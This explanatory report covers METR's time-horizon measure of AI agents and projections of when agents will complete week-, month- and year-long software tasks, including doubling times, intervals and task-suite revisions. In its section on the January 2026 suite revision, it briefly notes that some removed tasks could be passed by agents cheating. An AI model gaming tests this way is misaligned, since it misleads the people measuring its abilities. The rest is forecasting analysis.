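# When AI agents are projected to complete week-long and month-long tasks

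## What is being forecast, and how does a trend become a date?

The time horizon of an AI agent is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for the same work. An AI agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands on a computer, read the results and continue until it submits an answer. Kwa, West and colleagues at Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper's current version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Between those two releases, the time horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

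If the doubling continues, the horizon will eventually reach a week of human work, then a month, then a year. Many people have estimated when, and their answers differ by years. Much of the difference can arise even when they agree on the measurements, because they may start from the newest model or from a line through all the models, and may require a success rate of 50% or 80%.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its original task suite (TH1) from 170 tasks to 228 and called the result TH1.1 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further update in November 2026, with longer tasks that this report calls TH2. People often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures are complicated, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),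 which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

### How METR measures one agent

The first step is to time people doing the tasks. The TH1 tasks range from a three-second multiple-choice question (which of these files is a shell script?) to an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. One in between, writing a script to convert data files, takes 56 minutes. Kwa and colleagues paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of the longer tasks. METR's own staff did the very short ones, because the usual timing setup would have added more time to a two-second task than the task itself takes.

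A task's length is then the geometric mean of the times people took in their successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, said in the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take much longer than others and METR did not want the slow ones to dominate the estimate. METR also wanted people who would plausibly do such work in their jobs, since the time a random person needs to fix a neural network would not be very informative.

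METR drops failed attempts when it works out how long a task takes people. On the longer tasks, more than half of the attempts often failed, so the recorded time comes from the people who found the task manageable, and Kwa and colleagues think the ratings of these tasks may be too short. The people were also new to the code they worked on, so an "eight-hour task" is one that takes a competent newcomer eight hours. On a handful of real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

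Next the agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the 2025 paper. Every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything above it as a success. Success rates fall as human time rises, and for each agent METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve running between 0 and 1) to that decline:

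p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The fit gives h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

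*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that held the record in the first version of METR's paper, as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. With natural logarithms, these figures imply a β very close to 1, and at β = 1 the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). The chance of success then falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task, 20% on a four-hour task and about 2% on a 40-hour task.

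The success rate behind a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably solve some tasks of that length and always fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current measurements, reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

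The curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and estimated the shape of the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The relation was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters for projections because a trend line treats every doubling as an equal step, while some past doublings probably took little improvement in ability. A suite of mostly shorter tasks cannot show whether the relation stays straight for tasks of several weeks.

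### A month of whose time?

According to METR's page, a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run by itself. Confusing the two is the most common mistake. METR also notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a one-month horizon might therefore finish a month's work in days. An agent left running for a month may still have a one-hour horizon if it fails at most tasks that take a person longer than an hour.

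METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one without talking to the others.

It is less clear that this idea holds for month-long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that several people cannot usefully share the debugging of one failing test, whereas a month-long software project splits up quite well and a year-long one should nearly always be split up. If this pattern holds for projects of every length, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others carrying out the pieces. The later crossing dates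 would then mean little, since agents would already have the ability that mattered once they could do tasks of about two weeks. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this would fully work. She suggests that dividing up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the whole picture might itself be a two-month task. The projections therefore do not distinguish between two possible meanings of a "one-year horizon", which are success on something that really is a single year-long problem and success on a set of shorter problems plus the planning that connects them.

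Most projections use working time, so a week is 40 hours, a year is about 2,000 hours (50 weeks of 40 hours), and a month is 167 hours (a twelfth of a year). Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours for the month to make the comparison fair to people, who cannot work around the clock.

A calendar month has about 730 hours, 4.4 times as many as a work month. Using 730 hours in the calculation adds a little over two doublings, which makes the projected date about fifteen months later if the horizon doubles every 212 days and nine months later if it doubles every 129 days. A calendar week has 168 hours, almost exactly as many as a work month, so one person's "one-week" task can be the same length as another's "one-month" task.

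### Turning a doubling time into a date

A constant-doubling projection needs three numbers: a starting horizon with its date, a target length, and a doubling time. Then

waiting time = doubling time × log2(target length ÷ starting length)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings from the start to the target. Five doublings take 1 hour to 32 hours and six take it to 64, so a 40-hour week is 5.3 doublings from one hour. A work month is 7.4 doublings away, and a work year is almost exactly 11.

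The calculation starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and rounds its 59 minutes up to an hour. It uses a doubling time of 212 days, the figure Ord reports from the first version of METR's paper (the current version has 207). The trend reaches a work week after 5.3 doublings, or about 1,130 days, in March 2028. It reaches a work month after about 1,565 days, in June 2029, and a work year after about 2,325 days, in July 2031.

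The same calculation can be repeated from a starting point a year later. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A work week is 1.7 doublings away from that. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, which is close to the pace METR found for models released since 2023, it would reach a work week after 224 days, in September 2026. It would reach a work month in June 2027 and a work year in September 2028.

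One year of new data moved the projected date for one-month tasks two years earlier, and the date for one-year tasks nearly three years earlier. Both inputs changed at once, but swapping them one at a time shows how much each moved the dates.

| Start | Doubling time | Work week (40 h) | Work month (167 h) | Work year (2,000 h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, February 2025 | 212 days | March 2028 | June 2029 | July 2031 |
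| 12 hours, February 2026 | 212 days | February 2027 | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| 1 hour, February 2025 | 129 days | January 2027 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 129 days | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |

If the doubling time stays at 212 days, the newer starting point brings every date forward by a bit under 14 months, which is how far Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of the old schedule. The shorter doubling time moves later dates more, because it shortens every doubling still to come. From the 2025 start, it brings the one-week date forward by about 14 months, the one-month date by 20 months and the one-year date by 30 months. The two inputs therefore matter about equally for the one-week date, but the doubling time matters far more for the one-year date.

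Some writers give the growth rate per year instead. Doubling every 212 days means growing 3.3-fold a year, and doubling every 129 days means growing about sevenfold. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January 2026 revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

If the true horizon is half the measured one, every crossing date comes only one doubling time later. But the newest measurements are very uncertain. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 5.3 hours instead of 12, the projection with a 129-day doubling time reaches a work month in November 2027. With 66 hours, it does so in July 2026, and the model would already have passed the work week at release.

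The interval is that wide because the suite had few tasks that the model could not solve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR brackets a model between easy tasks that it solves and hard ones that it does not. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the suite with an estimated human time above 8 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on the longest tasks, the data provide little evidence of where the model's success curve should fall. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 suite. Every target in the table is longer than 16 hours, so projections from TH1.1 data extend the trend into task lengths that the suite could not measure well, as well as into later years.

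### A line through all the models, or the newest record?

The two worked runs start from a single record-holding model. In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues instead plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date, fit a straight line to all the points, and find the date when the line reaches the target. The line often won't pass through the newest model's point.

The model o3 was above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Starting from its 110 minutes in April 2025, with the paper's doubling time of 207 days, the formula gives December 2028 for a work month. METR's own projection from the line centres on mid-2029. Both use the same growth rate, so the half-year gap comes from how far o3 was above the line.

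Both methods have merit, but starting from the newest record relies on a less certain estimate. A line averages over many models, so one lucky or unlucky measurement does not move it much. A record is the highest of several noisy measurements, so it is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. Any one model's horizon also depends on which tasks METR used. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easier or harder ones shifts the estimates for all the models together. This moves the whole line up or down but changes its slope little, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the horizon of any particular model.

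But if progress sped up in 2024, a line fitted to all the points back to 2019 is too shallow, and it falls further below the real frontier each month. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year, or a doubling every 230 days, compared with the tenfold rate since. A forecaster can fit only the recent models instead, but there are few of them. The 2025 paper had seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and METR said it had low confidence in the trend for those years alone. The 2026 run in the table uses both a recent starting point and a recent growth rate, so if the speed-up is partly noise, the run counts the noise twice. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact.

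### Why 80% success comes later

Many people would not hand a month of work to a system that fails half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% a low bar and says the key problem with generative AI has been reliability, which a chart of 50% horizons does not address.

METR measures 80% horizons, and in the 2025 paper they are 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons of the same models. The two grow at nearly the same rate, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. The 80% horizon therefore reaches any given task length a roughly constant time after the 50% horizon does. A gap of 4 to 6 times is about 2 to 2.6 doublings, so the delay is 14 to 18 months at 212 days per doubling and 8 to 11 months at 129 days.

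The projection that starts in February 2025 gives later dates if it uses the 15-minute tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completes with 80% success. The date for tasks that take a work month moves from June 2029 to August 2030, and the date for a work year moves from July 2031 to September 2032. If the same ratio holds for Claude Opus 4.6, the 2026 projection reaches work-month tasks at 80% success between February and May 2028, instead of June 2027.

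Ord has a simple explanation for the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the task length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. On this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches has about a 50% chance of completing all three. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise.

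Ord's exponential curve fits METR's data about as well overall as the logistic curve, with one free parameter instead of two, but their predictions differ greatly on long tasks. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the logistic curve with β = 1 predicts 11% success on an eight-hour task, while the exponential predicts 0.4%. The predicted chance of an early success on a very long task therefore depends heavily on which curve is used, and the data provide little basis for choosing between them.

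Both curves put the 99% horizon far below the 50% horizon. The ratio is about a seventieth in Ord's model and a ninety-ninth in the logistic curve with β = 1. With a seven-month doubling time, Ord expects the 99% horizon to reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. Nobody has checked this by measurement. METR says that doing so would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. That is a reasonable guess, but there is no evidence for it above 80%. Marcus's objection is therefore sound against treating a 50% date as the date when agents can do the work dependably. It is weaker against the projections themselves, because as long as the trends stay parallel, a stricter standard delays the dates by a calculable number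 of doublings.

### What the intervals cover

Published projections usually include a range. METR calculates its ranges with a bootstrap, which estimates how much the result would vary with a slightly different sample of the same kind of data. Kwa and colleagues draw a random set of task families, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. They then draw tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, in the same way. They refit everything to the new sample, record the doubling time, and repeat the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the doubling times runs from 166 to 240 days.

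If the trend starts at one hour in February 2025, agents reach tasks one work month long in July 2028 at one end of that interval and around New Year 2030 at the other. METR also separately checked the one-month date by resampling the set of models, changing the settings of the fit, and multiplying each task's length by a random error as large as the errors in the human timings. The overall 80% interval was fairly narrow, at about two years.

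So the interval accounts for the luck of which tasks ended up in the suite, but only among tasks of the same sort. Every one of the 10,000 draws consists of tasks that a computer program can score, in which the agent deals with no other agents and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. If progress is slower on work without those features, redrawing will not reveal it. Redrawing also cannot reveal a bias shared by the people who supplied the times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Random errors in the timings can partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared bias stays in every redraw.

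The effect of a shared bias depends on its form. If every task length is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope. Even a factor of ten shifts the dates by only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at 212 days each. METR could therefore say in 2025 that such an error would still leave agents doing days or weeks of human work in under a decade. A bias that grows with task length is worse because it changes the slope, which determines the distant dates. Dropping human failures from the data may cause this kind of bias, since it affects long tasks the most. If so, the newest models' true horizons are longer than the measured ones, and METR has been underestimating the pace.

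The interval also leaves out any change in the trend itself, because each redraw extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart into the future. If growth speeds up, as accelerating projections assume, or slows down for lack of computing power, the actual date can fall well outside the range even if the statistics are sound. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to whether the tasks resemble real work, neither of which the two-year interval covers.

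## What did METR's 2025 paper project for one-month tasks?

In March 2025, METR projected that AI agents would be able to complete software tasks of one work month, with a 50% success rate, by about the end of the decade. In the abstract of their paper's first version, Kwa and colleagues wrote that this would happen within five years if their results held for real software work. The current, third version puts the central estimate in mid-2029. Both dates extend the seven-month doubling in task length, so they depend on how METR arrived at that figure.

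### Where the seven-month doubling came from

The tasks came from three collections. From HCAST came 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven more were eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. METR wrote the other 66, called SWAA (software atomic actions), for this paper. These are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The paper's first version covered 13 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

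METR wrote the very short, one-step tasks because an earlier trend, based only on HCAST and RE-Bench, had been too unstable to extrapolate. Across nine models from 2023 and 2024, the doubling time was about six months, but the error bars were very wide because only two of the models were from 2023. With the 2024 models alone, the doubling time fell to about three months. More data could only come from older models, but GPT-3 scored zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. Older models could sometimes complete the one-step tasks, which let METR extend the trend back to 2019. In the paper's first version, the doubling time for that longer trend was 212 days.

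The early part of the line rests on one-step questions and the later part mostly on longer projects. If projects are harder for AI in some way that human time does not capture, the slope could partly reflect the change of test. The jump in the models' success rates at the one-minute mark, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins, is some evidence of this. When Kwa and colleagues left out the one-step tasks and all models from before 2023, they got a doubling time of 191 days, which is close to 212.

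In the paper's third version, which adds OpenAI's o3, the same check gives a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 for the full trend line. METR says this difference is still within the margin of error. But if the trend starts at one-hour tasks in February 2025, the shorter doubling time moves the projected date for one-month tasks from May 2029 to August 2028.

### Why METR chose a month

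A work month is more than five times as long as the longest task in the suite. In a post accompanying the paper, Kwa and colleagues wrote that early 2025 models succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours. METR was therefore projecting far beyond anything it had seen an agent do.

METR extended its projection to one-month tasks for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had proposed rating AI systems by the time limit within which they outperform most human experts. According to Ngo, a system that beats experts who have a month could write large software applications or found a startup. Second, new employees need about a month before they begin to produce much value. An agent with a one-month horizon might therefore learn a workplace's background knowledge as a new employee does, and then take on work that requires it.

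Ngo's standard is much stricter than METR's, though. He meant a system that outperforms most experts at most tasks. An agent reaches METR's one-month horizon when it has an even chance of completing software tasks of that length, even if it is useless at other work, such as negotiating a lease. The capabilities Ngo listed explain why a month is an interesting length, but an agent could reach METR's 167-hour mark without having them.

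### How sensitive is the one-month date?

METR tested its projected date for one-month tasks by randomly altering its data and recalculating the date, 10,000 times for each kind of change. In the chart of results, each row shows one kind of change. The box covers the middle half of the dates, and the lines on either side extend to the 10th and 90th percentiles, an 80% interval.

One row comes from resampling the tasks and the agents' attempts at them, the same way METR did for the doubling time. The row for models comes from resampling the list of models, so one of the 10,000 lines might count GPT-4 twice and leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only about a dozen points, a few models at either end could determine the slope. GPT-2 is a particular worry because METR never ran it on the longer tasks. It cannot take in enough text for the agent program to work, so METR entered a zero for each of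 those tasks. Removing the zeros had a negligible effect on the results.

Another row varies the task weighting and the regularisation used in the statistical fit. Many HCAST tasks are variants of each other, such as crosswords of different sizes, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. Nine similar tasks then count as three. The alternative, weighting every task equally, lets large families dominate. Regularisation is a penalty that discourages extreme curves. Kwa and colleagues found that neither choice made much difference to the trend.

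In another row, METR accounts for possible errors in the human times by multiplying each task's length by a random factor. These times are quite uncertain because only 286 of about 460 human attempts on the HCAST tasks succeeded, and METR had to use its researchers' own estimates for 21 tasks.

Combining these changes produces the overall 80% interval of about two years. The chart also has a row based on the trend in 2024 and 2025 alone, which puts the date about two and a half years earlier, a shift larger than the full width of the interval. All the other rows are based on the 2019–2025 trend and cover only the smaller uncertainty in how precisely METR measured it.

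In the paper's worked example, the projected date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. The example starts from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and assumes a doubling every 218 days. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings away, so agents would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release, in the autumn of 2029. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

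### Which range did METR publish?

The first version of METR's paper projected that AI agents would be able to complete one-month tasks sometime between late 2028 and early 2031. The abstract's "within 5 years" would end in March 2030, so someone who read only the abstract could mistake a date well inside that range for a deadline.

The third version gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 in its introduction but ends the range at mid-2030 in its summary of the projection. The earlier end date is probably right, because it matches the stated interval of two years. It also fits the new data. METR had added o3, which was well above the old trend line, and the doubling time had fallen from 212 days to 207. Both changes should move the whole range earlier, and mid-2028 to mid-2030 is roughly half a year earlier than the original range at both ends. An end date of mid-2031 would be later than the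 original one, and there is no obvious reason why adding a strong new model would have that effect.

Most of o3's advantage was on the hardest tasks. It succeeded on 65% of HCAST attempts, compared with 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems o3 succeeded 40% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4%. The suite has only a few problems of that length, so it is hard to tell whether o3 was better at long tasks in general or just at this kind of research problem.

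### Week-long tasks, and a one-month date in 2027

In the companion post, Kwa and colleagues also wrote that if the six-year trend continued for another two to four years, AI agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. Counting from March 2025, that would be between March 2027 and March 2029. The calculation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone gives March 2028 for a 40-hour week, the midpoint of that range.

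METR was less sure of the growth rate than this range might suggest. In the same post, it said it was fairly confident only that the horizon doubles between one and four times a year. At four doublings a year, an agent with a one-hour horizon in February 2025 would reach a horizon of one work week by June 2026. At one doubling a year, it would take until mid-2030. The two-to-four-year range is based on the long-run trend and does not cover every growth rate METR considered plausible.

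METR projected in its post that AI agents would be able to complete month-long projects by the end of the decade if the long-run trend continued. The faster recent trend would move that date two and a half years earlier, to around 2027. A direct calculation gives a similar date: on METR's tasks, the horizon of the 2024 models doubled every 104 days, and at that rate a one-hour horizon in February 2025 would grow to a work week by the end of August 2026 and a work month in April 2027.

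METR did not adopt the 2027 date as its main projection because it had data on so few recent models. It thought recent progress might well be a better guide than progress before 2024, but it could not tell whether the speed-up was noise. It recommended a change-point analysis, a statistical test for whether a trend has shifted at some date, if growth stayed above the pre-2024 trend.

METR had reasons to expect that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete could speed up or slow down. AI companies had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions, rewarding them for the final result. This training might explain the faster growth since 2024, which could continue or turn out to be a one-time gain from easy improvements. Growth could also slow because companies had already increased the computing power used to train the leading models at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and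 it was unclear whether they could keep increasing it at that rate for another five years.

Kwa and colleagues also thought that AI would probably automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would shorten the time left to reach one-month tasks. On the long-run trend, agents reach tens of hours in 2027 or 2028. The mid-2029 date does not account for this speedup.

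### Does the trend hold outside the test suite?

The projection is about software tasks. METR's task suite is heavily weighted towards software engineering and machine learning, and none of the tasks requires a mouse. METR expected different time horizons in fields such as law, mathematics research or computational biology. It also ran several experiments to check whether the trend within software was an artefact of its own tasks.

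METR scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment, a scarce resource or unclear scoring. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8%, compared with what the task's length predicted. But progress over time was similar on messy and tidy tasks. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between 2023 and 2025.

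If the trends for more and less messy tasks generally stay parallel, messiness delays the one-month date without changing the growth rate. But the tasks tested were not very messy, averaging 3.2 out of 16, with none above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, and the experiment could not test whether the trends stay parallel at those levels.

Messiness can also affect people and AI differently. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones, and made the instructions vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report by the name in the instructions, which did not match the name in the file, and then guessed. With vaguer instructions, it searched more widely. This result comes from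 a single task.

METR then repeated the measurement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from large open-source software projects. The horizon again grew exponentially, but faster, doubling about every 70 days. Kwa and colleagues did not take this as evidence for an earlier date because they doubted the benchmark's human completion times, which are estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who already had a few hours' experience with the code. When METR had people do four of the problems labelled as taking under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

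Underestimating how long the easy problems take people makes weak models look worse than they are, and so makes later progress look faster. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from March 2024, had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and over six minutes on METR's tasks. Nine months later, o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. The horizon had grown about 60-fold on SWE-bench Verified but only sixfold on METR's tasks. The experiment supports exponential growth, but it is weak evidence about the rate.

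The last experiment used the real issues from METR's own software that contractors took much longer to resolve than maintainers did. One issue, which required adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. The AI models failed it in all 30 attempts. The contractors often didn't know the tools the software used. The models had that knowledge but struggled to navigate the larger codebase.

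METR's projected date depends on whether a one-month task means a month of work for a newcomer to the code or for someone who already knows it. If it means the latter, and newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long, the date is 16 to 28 months later at 207 days per doubling. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a newcomer who spends an hour on a five-minute fix is mostly learning the code, and learning takes up a smaller share of a month-long project. If learning doubles the length of the project, the delay is one doubling, or about seven months.

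Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of slower trends on the more realistic tasks, but they did not rule out meaningfully slower progress across the full range of a software engineer's work. Their experiments could detect large differences in the trend, but even a modest difference in doubling time adds up over five years.

### Why the paper has no accelerating forecast

METR's paper based its forecast on an exponential curve, although it also considered faster growth. It pointed out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate, because no task would be too long for it. If anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. The paper discussed possible causes of acceleration but did not quantify them. The exponential curve, with only two parameters, explained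 at least 96% of the variation, while a straight line and a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a finite date, both fitted the data poorly. With just 12 frontier models, a curve with more parameters would probably have fitted the noise.

Projecting a date under accelerating growth would have required a guess about how quickly growth speeds up, and the date depends heavily on that guess. If the first doubling after February 2025 takes 212 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, agents reach tasks that take a work month in April 2028. If each takes 20% less time, they reach them in mid-2027. The data up to 2025 were not enough to distinguish between these rates. Both dates fall between the 2027 date from the recent trend and the 2029 date from the long-run trend, so a forecast with this much acceleration would have added little to the range METR had already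 published.

### From a one-month coder to general AI

The paper's one-month date is when AI agents are projected to have an even chance of completing well-defined software tasks of that length. It is not a forecast of general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as a person. General AI would need further progress on reliability, on messier work and in other fields, and the paper doesn't estimate how long this progress would take.

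Even so, the projection counts against the most aggressive forecasts of early 2025 that general AI would arrive by about 2027. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every three and a half months leads to a one-month horizon in March 2027. If general AI came two years after that, which would be quick, it would arrive in 2029, or at the end of 2030 with the seven-month doubling. For general AI to arrive in 2027, either growth would have to accelerate well beyond the 2024 rate or a one-month coder would have to be nearly general AI already.

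The same calculation counts against the view that general AI is many decades away. An agent that could do a month of software work by itself could do a good part of the engineering in AI research, which might speed up the remaining steps toward general AI. The size of the speedup would depend on how much of that research is engineering and how much is waiting for experiments to run.

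## What dates follow from a constant doubling time and newer data?

AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, a web explainer for general readers last updated in March 2026, assumes that METR's seven-month doubling time continues. On that assumption, agents would reach coding tasks of one work day (8 hours) in 2027, one work week in 2028 and one work month in 2029. The one-month date matches the central estimate in METR's 2025 paper.

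Agents were already ahead of this schedule when AI Digest last updated it. The same page reports that they can do coding tasks that take people over 14 hours. That figure is probably METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from before 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The corrected estimate is about 12 hours, but on either figure agents had passed the 2027 milestone by February 2026. The schedule is late because it follows the average trend since 2019, and recent models are well above that trend. If we instead start from 14 hours in February 2026 and keep the seven-month doubling time, agents reach week-long work tasks around the end of 2026 and month-long ones in March 2028.

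AI Digest gives a faster schedule. It reports that horizons doubled every four months in 2024 and 2025, and that agents might reach month-long tasks in 2027 if this continues. It warns that a rate from so short a period is less robust, and that growth could slow down or speed up further. Both schedules use the same measurements, but their one-month dates are two years apart because they fit their trend lines to different models. METR's revision of its task suite in January 2026 made the choice of models matter more.

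### What changed in METR's task suite

For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that agents could pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-measured 14 models.

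The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate with the new suite. But METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest. If those estimated times are too long, the newest models' horizons are too long as well, and the trend looks steeper than it is.

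With the new suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the full series since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, although METR reused the old values for models from before 2023.

The recent trend became steeper because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. GPT-4 is the first point on a trend line that starts in 2023, so lowering it makes the line steeper. It is much closer to the middle of a line that starts in 2019, so lowering it changes that line's slope very little.

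The new testing software accounts for only a small part of this. METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower with Inspect, and o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78. But on the new tasks, the two programs gave nearly identical horizons for the three models METR compared. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

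The new 131-day figure is within the original suite's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days for the same period. This is limited evidence that the two estimates agree, because the interval shows how much the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different trend.

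Agents are projected to reach one-month tasks in March 2028 if the projection starts from Claude Opus 4.5 and uses the original suite's horizon and doubling time since 2023. With the TH1.1 figures for both, the date is September 2027, six months earlier. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shorter doubling time, and the higher starting horizon accounts for about three weeks.

### One-month dates under the three trends

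All three TH1.1 doubling times can start from the same point, which is Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Work week | Work month | Work year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | June 2027 | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | December 2026 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2027 |

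The earliest and latest dates are almost a year and a half apart for a work month and two and a half years apart for a work year.

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, measured with TH1.1, is 107 to 161 days, which puts the one-month date between May 2027 and February 2028. The interval for the trend since 2019, calculated with the original suite, is 162 to 223 days. These intervals do not quite overlap, so chance in which tasks METR included probably does not explain the whole difference between the long-run and recent rates. When both intervals were calculated with the original suite, they overlapped a good deal, so TH1.1 strengthened the evidence that growth had sped up.

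The 89-day figure has much weaker support. Only 11 of the models with TH1.1 estimates set a record when they came out, and even fewer of those date from 2024 or later. METR published no confidence interval for the figure. *METR Time Horizons*, which uses a similar rate, projects horizons of roughly six months in early 2028 if growth continues at that pace through 2027, but it treats that as unlikely and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

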